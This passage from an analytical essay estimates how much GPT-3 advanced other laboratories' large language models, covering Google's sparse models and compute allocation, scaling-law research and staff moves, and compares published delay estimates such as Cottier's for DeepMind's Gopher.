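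By October 2019 Google had good evidence that larger models did better, but much less reason to think that an enormous one was the best use of its chips. When the T5 team tested ways of spending four times as much compute on their small model, doubling both its size and its training time worked about as well as making it four times larger. A single fourfold increase could easily be too small to show the advantage of size that Kaplan and colleagues found three months later. And because the T5 team fine-tuned their models, their results couldn't show whether a larger one would learn from a few examples in its input.

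Raffel and colleagues expected scaling to remain promising as hardware got cheaper. But they also called for research into getting better results from models that needed less computing power, since many potential users had little of it. One method they listed was conditional computation, in which a network uses only some of its parameters for each input. Shazeer had been working on this since at least 2017, and Google's next general models used it.

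### How a sparse model works

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately after attention has brought in information from the others. A sparse model replaces some of these networks with a collection of alternatives, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token x and turns the scores h into probabilities:

pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x))

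The layer sends the token only to the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability. Adding experts gives the model more parameters, but the computation per token hardly changes as long as k stays the same.

Researchers had assumed that a router had to send each token to at least two experts, because it could only learn by comparing them. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, found that one was enough. Each expert can process only a fixed number of tokens, and any extra tokens skip that layer, so the team added a small penalty for uneven routing to the loss.

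Because of this design, a sparse model's parameter count is a poor guide to how it compares with GPT-3. The compute figures below come from Patterson and colleagues, except GLaM's, which is calculated by assuming six operations per active parameter per token over 600 billion tokens.

| Model | When trained | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
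| T5 | September 2019 | 11 billion | 11 billion | 4.05 × 10²² |
| GShard | April 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.33 × 10²² |
| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 8.22 × 10²² |
| GLaM | by December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | about 3.5 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 2020, or October 2019 on Cottier's guess | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |

Switch Transformer had more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it used less than 1% as many on each token and took about a quarter of the compute to train. It was much worse at recalling facts, scoring 47.5% on TriviaQA after fine-tuning, while GPT-3 scored 68.0% after seeing a single worked example.

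Counting only the active parameters would instead understate a sparse model, because the experts that one token doesn't use still store information that other tokens need. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) found that its larger sparse models beat dense models that used similar compute per token. A sparse parameter therefore contributes something, but much less than a dense one. Total training compute is a better basis for comparison than either parameter count, though it tends to understate how good a well-designed sparse model is.

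### The same evidence led to a different bet

Google trained GShard, a translation model, a month before the GPT-3 paper appeared, so its interest in sparse models wasn't a reaction to GPT-3. Switch Transformer reveals more about GPT-3's influence, because Google trained it five months after the paper. Fedus and colleagues cited both GPT-3 and the scaling laws, and agreed that simple networks with plenty of compute beat cleverer ones. They also took seriously Kaplan and colleagues' advice to train large models on relatively little text. But they concluded that the number of parameters might matter separately from the amount of computation, and looked for a way to add parameters without adding computation.

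A team at Google had read the scaling-law paper, had GPT-3 as an example, and included one of the inventors of the transformer, but it still used its compute on a sparse model that it tested mainly by fine-tuning. This is evidence against the idea that any rich laboratory would have built something like GPT-3 after reading the scaling-law paper. Without GPT-3 as an example, the argument for a large dense model would have been even weaker.

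GLaM came closer to GPT-3 in what it could do. It has 64 experts in every second layer and uses two of them for each token. Du and colleagues took 29 of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, leaving out translation and some artificial puzzles, and GLaM did better on average:

| Examples in the input | GPT-3 | GLaM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| One | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Several | 65.2 | 68.1 |

Training took 456 megawatt-hours of electricity, about a third as much as GPT-3, partly because the chips were newer. An earlier version of the model, trained on 280 billion tokens with roughly half of GPT-3's compute, already beat GPT-3 in four of six comparisons. Sparsity may not be the only reason, since the team also put a lot of work into filtering its web pages. In an experiment, a smaller model did consistently better when trained on 143 billion tokens of filtered pages than on an unfiltered collection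 of about 7 trillion tokens.

GLaM doesn't count as GPT-3-like under Cottier's definition because it is sparse. Sparsity is a better reason to exclude Switch Transformer than GLaM, which had more than enough compute, predicted text one token at a time and learned from examples at least as well as GPT-3. Excluding GLaM doesn't change the actual order of events, since Google had finished LaMDA's dense model by about the middle of 2021. It might matter in a world without GPT-3, where Google's first general model with GPT-3's abilities could well have been sparse. The definition would then date the arrival of those abilities too late.

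On the other hand, GLaM owed a good deal to GPT-3. Du and colleagues credited GPT-3 with showing that few-shot learning was feasible, and they copied its tests to compare the two models directly. If GPT-3 hadn't existed, they might have kept fine-tuning sparse models for some time before checking whether one could work without fine-tuning.

### The market for computing credits

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI while it was scaling up GPT-3, and later led Google's work on large language models for about a year. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a Latent Space podcast interview from March 2024, he recalled waking up anxious every day during the GPT-3 project because he assumed that Noam Shazeer was doing the same thing at Google with far more hardware. He learned why Google had been slow only after he moved there.

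Google Brain, the company's main AI research group in California, gave its researchers credits to spend on chips, at prices that varied with supply and demand. Luan said anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. He thought Google should have given Shazeer half of its chips, and that if it had, "they would have destroyed us."

Between September 2019 and October 2020, Google trained four models that together used about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or four-fifths of what GPT-3 took. It split this compute between a survey of training methods (T5), a chatbot (Meena), a translation system (GShard) and a test of sparse networks (Switch Transformer). OpenAI also concentrated its computing power into a shorter period. To finish GPT-3's training in 14.8 days, as OpenAI did, Google would have needed about 5,800 chips running at the speed it reached with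 Meena, for which it used 1,024.

All of this was small for Google as a whole. According to figures from Patterson and colleagues, training GPT-3 took about 0.01% as much electricity as Google used in 2019. The shortage was inside the research group, and Google's executives could have ended it if they had thought a language model was worth the trouble.

Luan was well placed to know, but he had reasons to tell the story this way, since he was running his own start-up, Adept, and used the comparison to argue that small, focused companies beat large ones. The market also can't have been as strict as he makes it sound. The Meena team got enough chips in 2019 to pass Cottier's threshold, and the LaMDA team later got enough to exceed GPT-3's compute. A determined group could evidently collect enough credits for a run of about GPT-3's size, though perhaps not for a much larger one.

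His remedy might not have produced a GPT-3 either. The trillion-parameter model that Shazeer had been talking about since 2017 was probably a sparse one, since he published his work on experts and routers that year and later built such a model in Switch Transformer. With half of Google's chips, he might have built a bigger sparse model first.

When Latent Space asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, about Luan's account in February 2026, he said he would "somewhat agree". He added that he had once written a one-page memo calling it stupid to divide the company's chips and best people among so many projects. The memo led to Gemini, a single model that Google's researchers built together. Dean's account is more convincing than Luan's in one respect, because he had helped lead the organisation he was criticising.

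But the memo came too late to have led to PaLM. Dean's examples of the duplicated work include DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022. Google merged Brain with DeepMind only in April 2023. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI. Dean told Fortune (2024) that the merged group could put its compute into one large effort instead of several fragmented ones. So Google built PaLM while its researchers were still divided, and brought them together a year later under pressure from competitors.

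### What Google's leaders thought language models were worth

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, attributes the problem to the company's leadership. In a December 2025 talk at Stanford (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025), he said Google had "for sure messed up" after publishing the transformer paper in 2017. He said the company hadn't taken the invention seriously enough or invested in scaling up the compute behind it, and had been afraid to show people chatbots that say foolish things.

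In the same answer, Brin said that Google's long investment in data centres and its own AI chips had helped it catch up. His point was that Google had the computing capacity but used too little of it for language models. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate his own company's mistake, so the general point is very credible. However, he was speaking with hindsight, and he says only that the underinvestment lasted "a number of years".

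Brin's and Dean's accounts make a long delay more plausible, though neither was asked what Google would have done if OpenAI had never built GPT-3. Google had the transformer in 2017 and evidence from T5 in 2019, but its leaders still didn't set aside chips for one big model. Even GPT-3 didn't change this quickly. The credit market was still operating during Luan's year at Google, which was probably mostly 2021, since he founded Adept in January 2022.

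However, a GPT-3-sized run kept getting easier to arrange without any change of mind at the top. Google was already installing a new generation of chips by April 2021. Du and colleagues trained GLaM on 1,024 of them, and at that speed the same number of chips could do all of GPT-3's training in about seven weeks. With the chips Google used for Meena, it would have taken twelve. Reaching Cottier's threshold would have taken only about two weeks, roughly half as long as Switch Transformer's run on the older chips. If 20 colleagues had to give up their credits for a giant job in 2019, perhaps 11 would have been enough by late 2021. (This assumes that everyone else's appetite for chips stayed the same, which it probably didn't.)

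The best reason not to infer a delay of five or ten years from Google's reluctance is that a dense model past the threshold would at some point have been an ordinary research project. Someone would have trained one to extend a graph or to compare with a sparse model. The GLaM team did almost exactly that. The 2022 conference version of their paper lists a dense model that they trained on GLaM's text for comparison. It had 137 billion parameters, the same as LaMDA, and would have passed the threshold after about 120 billion tokens, less than half of what GPT-3 processed.

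Without GPT-3, Google's general-purpose researchers would probably have produced a dense model of this kind in 2022 or 2023. 2022 seems more likely if they had kept scaling up T5, and 2023 if they had stayed with sparse models until those stopped improving.

### What PaLM adds

PaLM showed that Google could build a dense general-purpose model larger than GPT-3. Training a model with PaLM's 540 billion parameters takes about 3.2 trillion FLOP per token, so it passes Cottier's threshold after 31 billion tokens. Training it on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, would take almost 10²⁴ FLOP, three times GPT-3's total. At the speed of GLaM's run, 1,024 chips would need about 20 weeks for that, so a project of this size calls for many more chips working on the same job.

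Google's software for doing this was called Pathways, which gave PaLM (Pathways Language Model) its name. *Pathways* (2022), published the month before PaLM, describes how one program can direct thousands of chips at once. The software kept 2,048 chips almost fully busy. It could also split a transformer between two groups of chips connected only by the data centre's ordinary network, with little loss of speed, so researchers no longer needed all their chips in one place. But someone at Google must also have been willing by then to give a great many chips to one dense model.

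PaLM was published in April 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, but that gap doesn't show when Google would have built such a model alone. Google's researchers had been studying GPT-3 since at least the Switch Transformer project, and by 2022 Google also had LaMDA and GLaM, both of which drew on GPT-3. Any of this could have brought PaLM forward by a few months or by several years. PaLM's size also makes it a poor guide to when a smaller model would have appeared, because a company trying to beat models of 280 and 530 billion parameters needs a much larger model than a company that only wants to see whether scaling works.

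Google's chatbot team would probably still have been the first at the company to have a comparable dense model, between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The general-purpose groups improve Google's chances of having one by the end of 2022, but by less than a separate company would, because both lines depended on the same executives and competed for the same chips, and Shazeer worked on both. A general cutback on large models at Google would probably have slowed both lines.

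## What other laboratories owed to GPT-2, the scaling-law paper and former OpenAI staff

The dates estimated so far for Google, DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft are mostly based on the assumption that these companies could still read about GPT-2 and the scaling laws. If OpenAI had never scaled language models, they would have had neither, and they could not have hired people who had built such models at OpenAI. The extra delay depends on how soon others would have published similar results and trained people with the same experience.

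### The first GPT and Google's BERT

The first GPT is a borderline case of OpenAI's bet, because it was so small that OpenAI could have published it in June 2018 and then spent its compute on robots or video games. Google responded four months later with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a transformer trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT uses only the text to the left. The researchers made the smaller of their two models the same size as GPT and kept many other design choices as close to GPT's as possible, so that they could measure the benefit of using both sides. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT averaged 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger one 82.1.

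Google clearly used GPT as a reference point, but GPT had borrowed more than the transformer from Google. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google pre-trained networks on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned them. In January 2018, a Google team that included Noam Shazeer cut the transformer down to the left-to-right half that GPT uses, to write Wikipedia-style articles. With so many people working on the same idea, something like BERT would probably have appeared by 2019 even without GPT.

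BERT also gave Google evidence that larger models performed better. The larger version had 340 million parameters and the smaller one 110 million, and the extra size helped most where labelled training examples were scarce. The score rose from 52.1 to 60.5 on a grammar test with 8,500 training examples, but only from 84.6 to 86.7 on a test of logical inference with 392,000.

BERT was a poor starting point for building a model like GPT-3, because it was trained to fill gaps in a text and GPT-3 does almost everything by continuing one. Devlin and colleagues argued that left-to-right models were at a disadvantage and that using them could be "very harmful" for tasks such as question answering, and BERT's scores supported them. Without GPT-2, few people would have had a good answer to this argument, and laboratories might have spent 2019 and 2020 building bigger BERTs. Left-to-right models would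 still have been used for chatbots and translation, which have to write their output. But GPT-2 gave researchers a reason to scale them up for everything else, and this may have been its most important effect on other laboratories.

### Models built on GPT-2

Nvidia's Megatron-LM owed more to GPT-2 than any other large model that followed. Shoeybi and colleagues described its design as "similar to GPT-2" and trained it partly on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web pages OpenAI had collected. They also broke GPT-2's record on the LAMBADA benchmark. Microsoft then copied Megatron-LM's training schedule for Turing-NLG, which therefore drew indirectly on GPT-2 too.

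Nvidia wanted to show off its chips and software, though, and could have done so with another model. In the same paper, the team scaled BERT up to 3.9 billion parameters and set a record on the RACE reading test. BERT's original design got worse as it grew, until the team changed where each layer rescales its internal numbers. They could evidently solve such a problem without OpenAI solving it first.

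Their method of splitting a layer among chips used ideas similar to those in Mesh-TensorFlow, a Google tool that Shazeer and others had published in November 2018, three months before GPT-2 came out. Shazeer and his colleagues had used it to train transformers with up to 5 billion parameters, over three times GPT-2's size, for translation and for predicting text. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed, because the results were translation scores and perplexities. GPT-2's influence came much more from the pages of readable sample text released with it, and from its ability to attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for, than from its size.

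DeepMind borrowed GPT-2's design for Gopher, but it could have started from Transformer-XL, a language model that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google had published a month before GPT-2. Rae and colleagues did take their method of tracking distances between tokens from that model. Even the dimensions of their 117-million-parameter model, 12 layers and a width of 768, aren't distinctively OpenAI's. *Language Models with Transformers* (2019) points out that the first GPT and the smaller BERT share them.

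T5 is closer to BERT than to GPT-2. Its gap-filling training task adapts BERT's, and the T5 team based the size of their standard model on the smaller version of BERT. They tested GPT-2's method of keeping only web pages that Reddit users had voted up, but trained their largest models on their own collection. Meena used a Google architecture. Without GPT-2's design, most of these teams would therefore have needed some extra weeks or months of tuning.

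Cottier and colleagues looked at the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023 and found that their developers had adopted OpenAI's innovations about a third as often as Google's. But this count of techniques leaves out OpenAI's main contribution, which was the decision to spend millions of dollars on a familiar design.

### How small experiments forecast a large one

The scaling-law paper made that decision easier, because a laboratory could estimate a large model's loss before paying for it. If loss follows a power law, then each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes OpenAI's fitted curve:

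L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Suppose a laboratory knows nothing about the curve, trains one model with 1 unit of compute and another with 10, and measures losses of 2.57 and 2.30. The exponent is then log₁₀(2.57 / 2.30) ≈ 0.048. GPT-3 took 3,640 units, or 364 times as much as the second model, so its forecast loss is

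L = 2.30 × 364^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73

At the price per operation implied by Cottier's $12 million estimate for GPT-3, the two small runs would cost about $36,000 together. A careful laboratory would pay for dozens of such runs, to check that the points really lie on a straight line and that each model is the best one for its budget, but the total would still be a small fraction of the cost of the big model. An exponent that is 10% too high or too low also changes the forecast loss by only about 3%.

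The curve doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.73 can do. GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, which was about 2.3 nats, though the two models were tested on different texts. Gwern Branwen writes in the same essay that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have measured GPT-2 in bits and GPT-3 in nats, a larger unit. A manager in 2019 would have had to decide whether cutting the loss by a quarter was worth $12 million, with no way to predict few-shot learning from the graph.

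### Baidu's curve, two years earlier

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had done very similar work before the scaling-law paper. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) divided large datasets into pieces, each about twice the size of the last, searched for the best model for each piece, and plotted the error. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, using about 50 years of GPU time in all. In every plot, part of the curve followed a power law.

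Hestness and colleagues found that the loss of models that predict words fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.066, so ten times the text cut it by 14%. Two different recurrent networks gave almost the same exponent. A better design lowered the loss at every data size but did not make it fall more steeply as data grew. They suggested using such curves to work out how much computing a target accuracy would require, which is more or less what OpenAI did with GPT-3.

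They didn't plot loss against compute, but readers could have worked out the relationship. For their main word models, loss fell as data to the power −0.066, and the best model size grew as data to the power 0.69. If compute is proportional to model size times data, it grows as data to the power 1.69, so loss falls as compute to the power −0.066 / 1.69 ≈ −0.039. The table compares this with OpenAI's results.

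| Effect of ten times the compute | Baidu's figures (2017) | OpenAI's figures (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss | 9% | 10% |
| Growth in model size | 2.6-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Growth in text | 3.9-fold | 1.9-fold |

The agreement on loss is surprisingly good, given how different the networks and text were. Hestness and colleagues' advice on model size is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's, partly because they were looking for the best model for a given amount of data, not the best use of a given amount of compute. A laboratory that followed their figures anyway would have built a smaller model than GPT-3 and trained it on more text. That model would still have passed Cottier's test, and might have been better for its cost, since DeepMind later showed with Chinchilla that OpenAI had used too little text.

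There were good reasons why the Baidu result didn't start a race. Recurrent networks were slow to train at scale. Baidu trained them on the Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of shuffled sentences, so the models could learn nothing about longer passages. Devlin and colleagues avoided the benchmark for that reason. The exponent of 0.066 was also discouraging, because it meant that halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need much more data to improve much, and hoped that someone would find a way to make the curve steeper. That was a sensible reading, but OpenAI looked at a similar curve and decided to pay for the data and compute.

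### Other work on scale before 2020

In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula that covered model size as well as data:

error ≈ a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is the size of the model, and the other letters are constants fitted to small experiments. The formula predicted the error of larger models on both images and text. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld's later thesis, names the Baidu study as the most relevant earlier work and doesn't start from OpenAI's. Rae and colleagues likewise credit another group with finding a power law for recurrent language models independently of Kaplan.

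Shazeer was pursuing very large models before the transformer existed. In January 2017, he and other Google researchers described sparse recurrent networks with up to 137 billion parameters, close to GPT-3's 175 billion. Their language models improved up to 68 billion parameters and then got worse at 137 billion, possibly because each token used too little of the network. This was weak evidence that a large dense model would work, but it shows that Google had the idea of building enormous models without OpenAI.

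If OpenAI hadn't published the scaling laws, someone else would probably have fitted similar curves for transformers within about a year. Most of the pieces were public by September 2019, and transformers were by then the obvious architecture to test. Google was interested later, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), a study of why the power laws arise, came partly out of an internship there. Google's later interest is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI, though, because GPT-3 was already famous by then and Kaplan co-wrote the paper.

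It is much less clear that anyone would have acted on the curves. By October 2019, Mostofa Patwary from the Baidu team was working on Megatron-LM at Nvidia, and his former colleagues Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou were working on T5 at Google. Both companies therefore employed people who had measured these power laws, but that wasn't enough to lead either one to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters.

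In 2020, Branwen argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people but didn't believe in scaling as OpenAI's leaders did. He was too pessimistic about DeepMind, which was training Gopher within about three months after he wrote that no rival had matched even Turing-NLG. But DeepMind had seen GPT-3 by then, so his argument holds up better for the years before GPT-3 came out in May 2020, which are the ones that matter here.

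### What people took with them

Some of OpenAI's belief in scaling came from Baidu. Dario Amodei worked there on a speech recogniser called Deep Speech 2, then worked at Google before joining OpenAI. Hestness and colleagues cite Deep Speech 2 as an earlier case of error falling as a power law with more data. People were taking the idea from one company to another years before OpenAI published its scaling-law paper.

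Former OpenAI staff later took their experience with large language models to other laboratories. Geoffrey Irving probably made the largest difference, because DeepMind's scale-up began soon after he joined in October 2019. Irving had started a team at OpenAI in 2018 to fine-tune language models using human judgements, and the team had built much of the software for large models alongside the work on GPT-2. Without that experience, DeepMind might have begun its project a year later, or left it to people with less conviction.

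David Luan had less effect on when large language models arrived. He joined Google after GPT-3 was public, and his colleagues there already knew how to build large models. PaLM's long list of authors includes him, but also Shazeer, Narang and Jacob Devlin, *BERT*'s first author.

Rivals gained from people OpenAI had trained, which makes OpenAI look more important, but OpenAI had also taken people from those rivals. Ilya Sutskever, Amodei, Irving and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, had all worked at Google. Before co-founding OpenAI, Sutskever led the work on Seq2Seq LSTM, Google's unusually large translation model from 2014. If OpenAI had never existed, some of these people would probably have stayed at Google and argued for bigger language models there.

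Having a few more researchers at Google who agreed with Shazeer would have shortened the delay, though it's hard to say by how much. He was already making the argument there, but by Luan's account the market for computing credits held him back. With allies, he would at least have had more credits to pool, and together they might have persuaded an executive. But they could not have directed most of Google's computing power, as a handful of believers could at OpenAI because it was small.

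If OpenAI had existed but worked on something else, the same people might have stayed there and scaled up robotics. In that case, Google would have gained nothing from their not working on language models.

### How settled the bet was inside OpenAI

These people also don't appear to have arrived at OpenAI with the plan already in mind. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Elon Musk that several separate problems stood between them and AI. He thought large computing clusters were worth having but mattered less than new ideas. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, who was later first author on both the GPT and GPT-2 papers, helped build a prototype that trained recurrent language models on human feedback, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

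Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, was much less impressed by its language work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid", according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). Brockman said Musk told the researchers that "kids on the internet" could do better. WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* reports that Radford showed Musk the system. Brockman said Radford was so demoralised that he almost gave up AI research.

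Brockman had an obvious reason to tell this story, because Musk was suing him and OpenAI, and the company's defence was partly that Musk had been unfit to run it. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict doesn't confirm what Musk said about a chatbot years earlier. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, four months before the first GPT came out, so the system he saw was probably an early version of it or something older.

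Musk's opinion in 2017 or early 2018 is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's staff agreed on GPT-3 two years later, after he had left. Even with these doubts, the story is a useful reminder that OpenAI might never have scaled language models. One of its funders reportedly thought they were hopeless, and it may have come close to losing Radford, the researcher who did most to start its work on them. If he had left, OpenAI might have continued with games and robots instead.

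Without GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling-law paper, Google's chatbot team would probably have been the first to build a GPT-3-like model, because it depended least on OpenAI. It might have taken three to twelve months longer than if only GPT-3 had been missing, and would have spent most of that extra time discovering that its models should be much larger. DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft could each easily have lost a year or more.

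## Putting the cases together: estimates of the advance

If OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2, another laboratory would probably have built a model like GPT-3 in 2021, roughly 16 to 24 months after OpenAI finished its own. If OpenAI had never scaled language models, the delay would more likely have been two to three years. Published guesses range from six months to seven years, but the people who made them were often estimating different things.

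### Cottier's six months

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by six months each, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. This is a rival's speed-up, Sᵢ in the formula for the advance, so the lag still has to be added.

He based his six-month estimate on his 11-month trend surprise, the publicity that followed GPT-3, and comments from people who had worked on large language models. Irving remembered a push but didn't say how long it lasted. The unnamed researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had advanced others' work by about a year. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer, told Cottier that somebody else would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, but it was impossible to make an educated guess about when. Turc also doubted that Google would have made it a priority.

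The six months is a judgement based on very little measurement, and Cottier's wide interval reflects that. The histories of the individual projects suggest similar lengths of time, perhaps three to nine months for DeepMind and three months to a year for Google's chatbot team. That agreement adds only a little support, because the DeepMind figure depends on the same remark by Irving.

Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published the relevant papers, it would have taken six months, with the same interval as before, for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. Six months is reasonable for the scaling laws, since Rosenfeld and others were already close, but it is too short for the model. In November 2020, six months after the GPT-3 paper came out, DeepMind was still training Gopher, even though it had read the paper. For the estimate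 to hold, some laboratory would have had to build a comparable model faster without OpenAI's papers than any known laboratory did with them.

This could have happened if a rival had a nearly identical model in May 2020 and put it aside. Cottier thinks such a rival would probably have done more work to make its result look new, and would have published within six months. Nobody did, so he gives the scenario less than even odds. DeepMind kept quiet about Gopher for a year after training it, which weakens his argument. But there is no sign that any rival had such a model in May 2020, and DeepMind is still the earliest known rival.

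### The 2020 argument about belief in scaling

In mid-2020, Branwen gave a reason to expect a much longer wait. He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea, and would build something like GShard mainly because it might improve Google Translate. He thought DeepMind's leaders expected to spend another decade or two inventing the parts of general intelligence one at a time, guided by neuroscience. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it couldn't win that way and had little to lose by betting on a simpler idea. Its competitors could copy the results fairly easily, but he wrote that they lacked "the courage of their convictions."

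Branwen didn't say how long this would hold them back. Another commentator inferred from his argument that, without OpenAI, vastly larger models would probably not have arrived for years. A third objected that companies didn't have to share OpenAI's beliefs, because commercial pressure would lead them to the same result in smaller steps. This commentator put the difference at no more than "a handful of years", and gave the example of OpenAI reaching advanced AI in 2024 and someone else in 2026.

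Branwen didn't dispute the handful of years, but replied that a gap of that size would determine who got there first. The two sides therefore disagreed much less about the length of the delay than about whether it mattered. They were also talking mostly about the future. The discussion began with what would happen if OpenAI changed direction the next day, when everyone had already seen GPT-3, and it concerned systems far more capable than GPT-3. A handful of years is best read as a rough upper limit on the advance rather than an estimate of it.

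Branwen's more general reason for pessimism was that few people who believe in an unproven idea can afford to test it until it is as cheap as AlexNet was. But Google and DeepMind could already afford GPT-3-like models. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, so a model that just met his threshold, with about a third of the compute, would have cost about $4 million. Google had paid for slightly more compute than that to train Meena before GPT-3 came out, and DeepMind had done the same for AlphaStar. Both companies only had to be persuaded to spend that much on a different kind of model.

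In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen also thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to revise their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Two years later he wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. He added that he hadn't really expected otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier prediction.

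DeepMind's leaders were evidently easier to persuade than he thought, so they might have come round without GPT-3. But they changed course after seeing it, which is also what we would expect if they had needed it. Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) describes scaling as still a minority view among researchers, many of them hostile to it, even after several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3. Without GPT-3, scaling would have had even less support. But he considered delays caused by a few individuals or a bad economy fairly harmless, because developers can make up the lost time later as long as hardware keeps improving.

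In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, from August 2024, Branwen called GPT-3 "the crucial test" of scaling. Dull results would have counted strongly against the idea. He thought most people had missed what was coming because they didn't know about earlier results, such as Baidu's curves from 2017, and because they believed clever algorithms mattered more than computing power. He blamed that belief partly on research papers, which tend to give a tidy account of where an idea came from and leave out the trial and error.

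In the same interview, Branwen recalled that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had spent years extrapolating from growth in computing power and had predicted the first general-purpose system for around 2019. Branwen had said in 2020 that he wasn't sure what Legg still believed. But DeepMind's founders hadn't all shared Hassabis's doubts, and a team asking for chips might have found a sympathetic listener, which makes a wait of many years at DeepMind less likely. Branwen didn't estimate, in either the follow-up or the interview, when someone else would have built GPT-3.

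### Guesses about ChatGPT and later systems

The longest published guess is 3 to 7 years. A commentator made it after GPT-4 came out, estimating how much later others would have developed abilities similar to ChatGPT's if OpenAI had neither scaled up GPT-2 nor invested in training models on people's ratings of their answers. That scenario removes two of OpenAI's bets, so the delay should be longer than if only GPT-3 were removed. The commentator wasn't confident in the number and asked for better-informed estimates.

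The guess means that a system comparable to ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, would have appeared between late 2025 and late 2029. This seems too late for the technology. Google had tuned LaMDA on crowd workers' ratings and published the results by January 2022, and the project had started before GPT-2. Even if losing OpenAI's work had set the team back two years, it would have had a capable chatbot by early 2024. The guess is more plausible as an estimate of when the public could have used such a system, because Google was reluctant to release its chatbots.

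Another participant in that discussion thought Google and others were only about six months away from releasing products. Pichai similarly suggested nine months. Both estimates could be right, but they are weak evidence about GPT-3's effect, because by 2022 these companies had been learning from it for two years.

Public reaction is even harder to date than a product. In a later note added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen wrote that his most important wrong prediction had been that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly. ChatGPT panicked them into doing so. He thought nobody inside or outside OpenAI could have foreseen this, and that the same reaction might not have come until GPT-4 or a later version of Anthropic's Claude.

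Some estimates concern a much later event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant supposed that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that this increase of 2 to 5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The guess covers only the effect of the money, and the participant thought ChatGPT had sped things up in other ways too. An advance of a few weeks for AGI is compatible with one of 20 months for the first GPT-3-like model, because many other things also determine when AGI arrives.

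Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate for GPT-3 since Cottier's. The nearest recent attempt is fiction. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a world without OpenAI, DeepMind or any early concern about AI safety. Cloud companies there sell models somewhat better than GPT-2 as routine business software, and the public first notices language models in 2025. Developers then catch up quickly, helped by cheaper and more plentiful chips, and by 2027 they have nearly reached the level of a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. The long initial delay comes partly from removing DeepMind and slowing the rest of deep learning. The story's author says none of it is evidence, so the estimates below don't use it, but it illustrates how the first large models could arrive years late and later ones hardly late at all.

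### The calculation for Gopher

DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020. Adding Cottier's six months gives June 2021. If OpenAI finished GPT-3 in October 2019, as he guesses, the wait is

14 months of lag + 6 months of speed-up = 20 months

Using publication dates in the same sum gives a lag of 19 months, from the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 to the Gopher paper in December 2021, and a total of 25 months.

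It is easy to mix up training dates and publication dates. Counting from May 2020, when OpenAI published, to June 2021, when DeepMind would have finished training, gives only 13 months, because it leaves out the seven months between GPT-3's training and its paper and the year that DeepMind took to publish. Counting from the end of GPT-3's training to a Gopher paper six months late gives 32 months. The table shows the estimates at the ends of Cottier's interval.

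| Speed-up of DeepMind | Training to training | Publication to publication | GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15 months | 20 months | 8 months |
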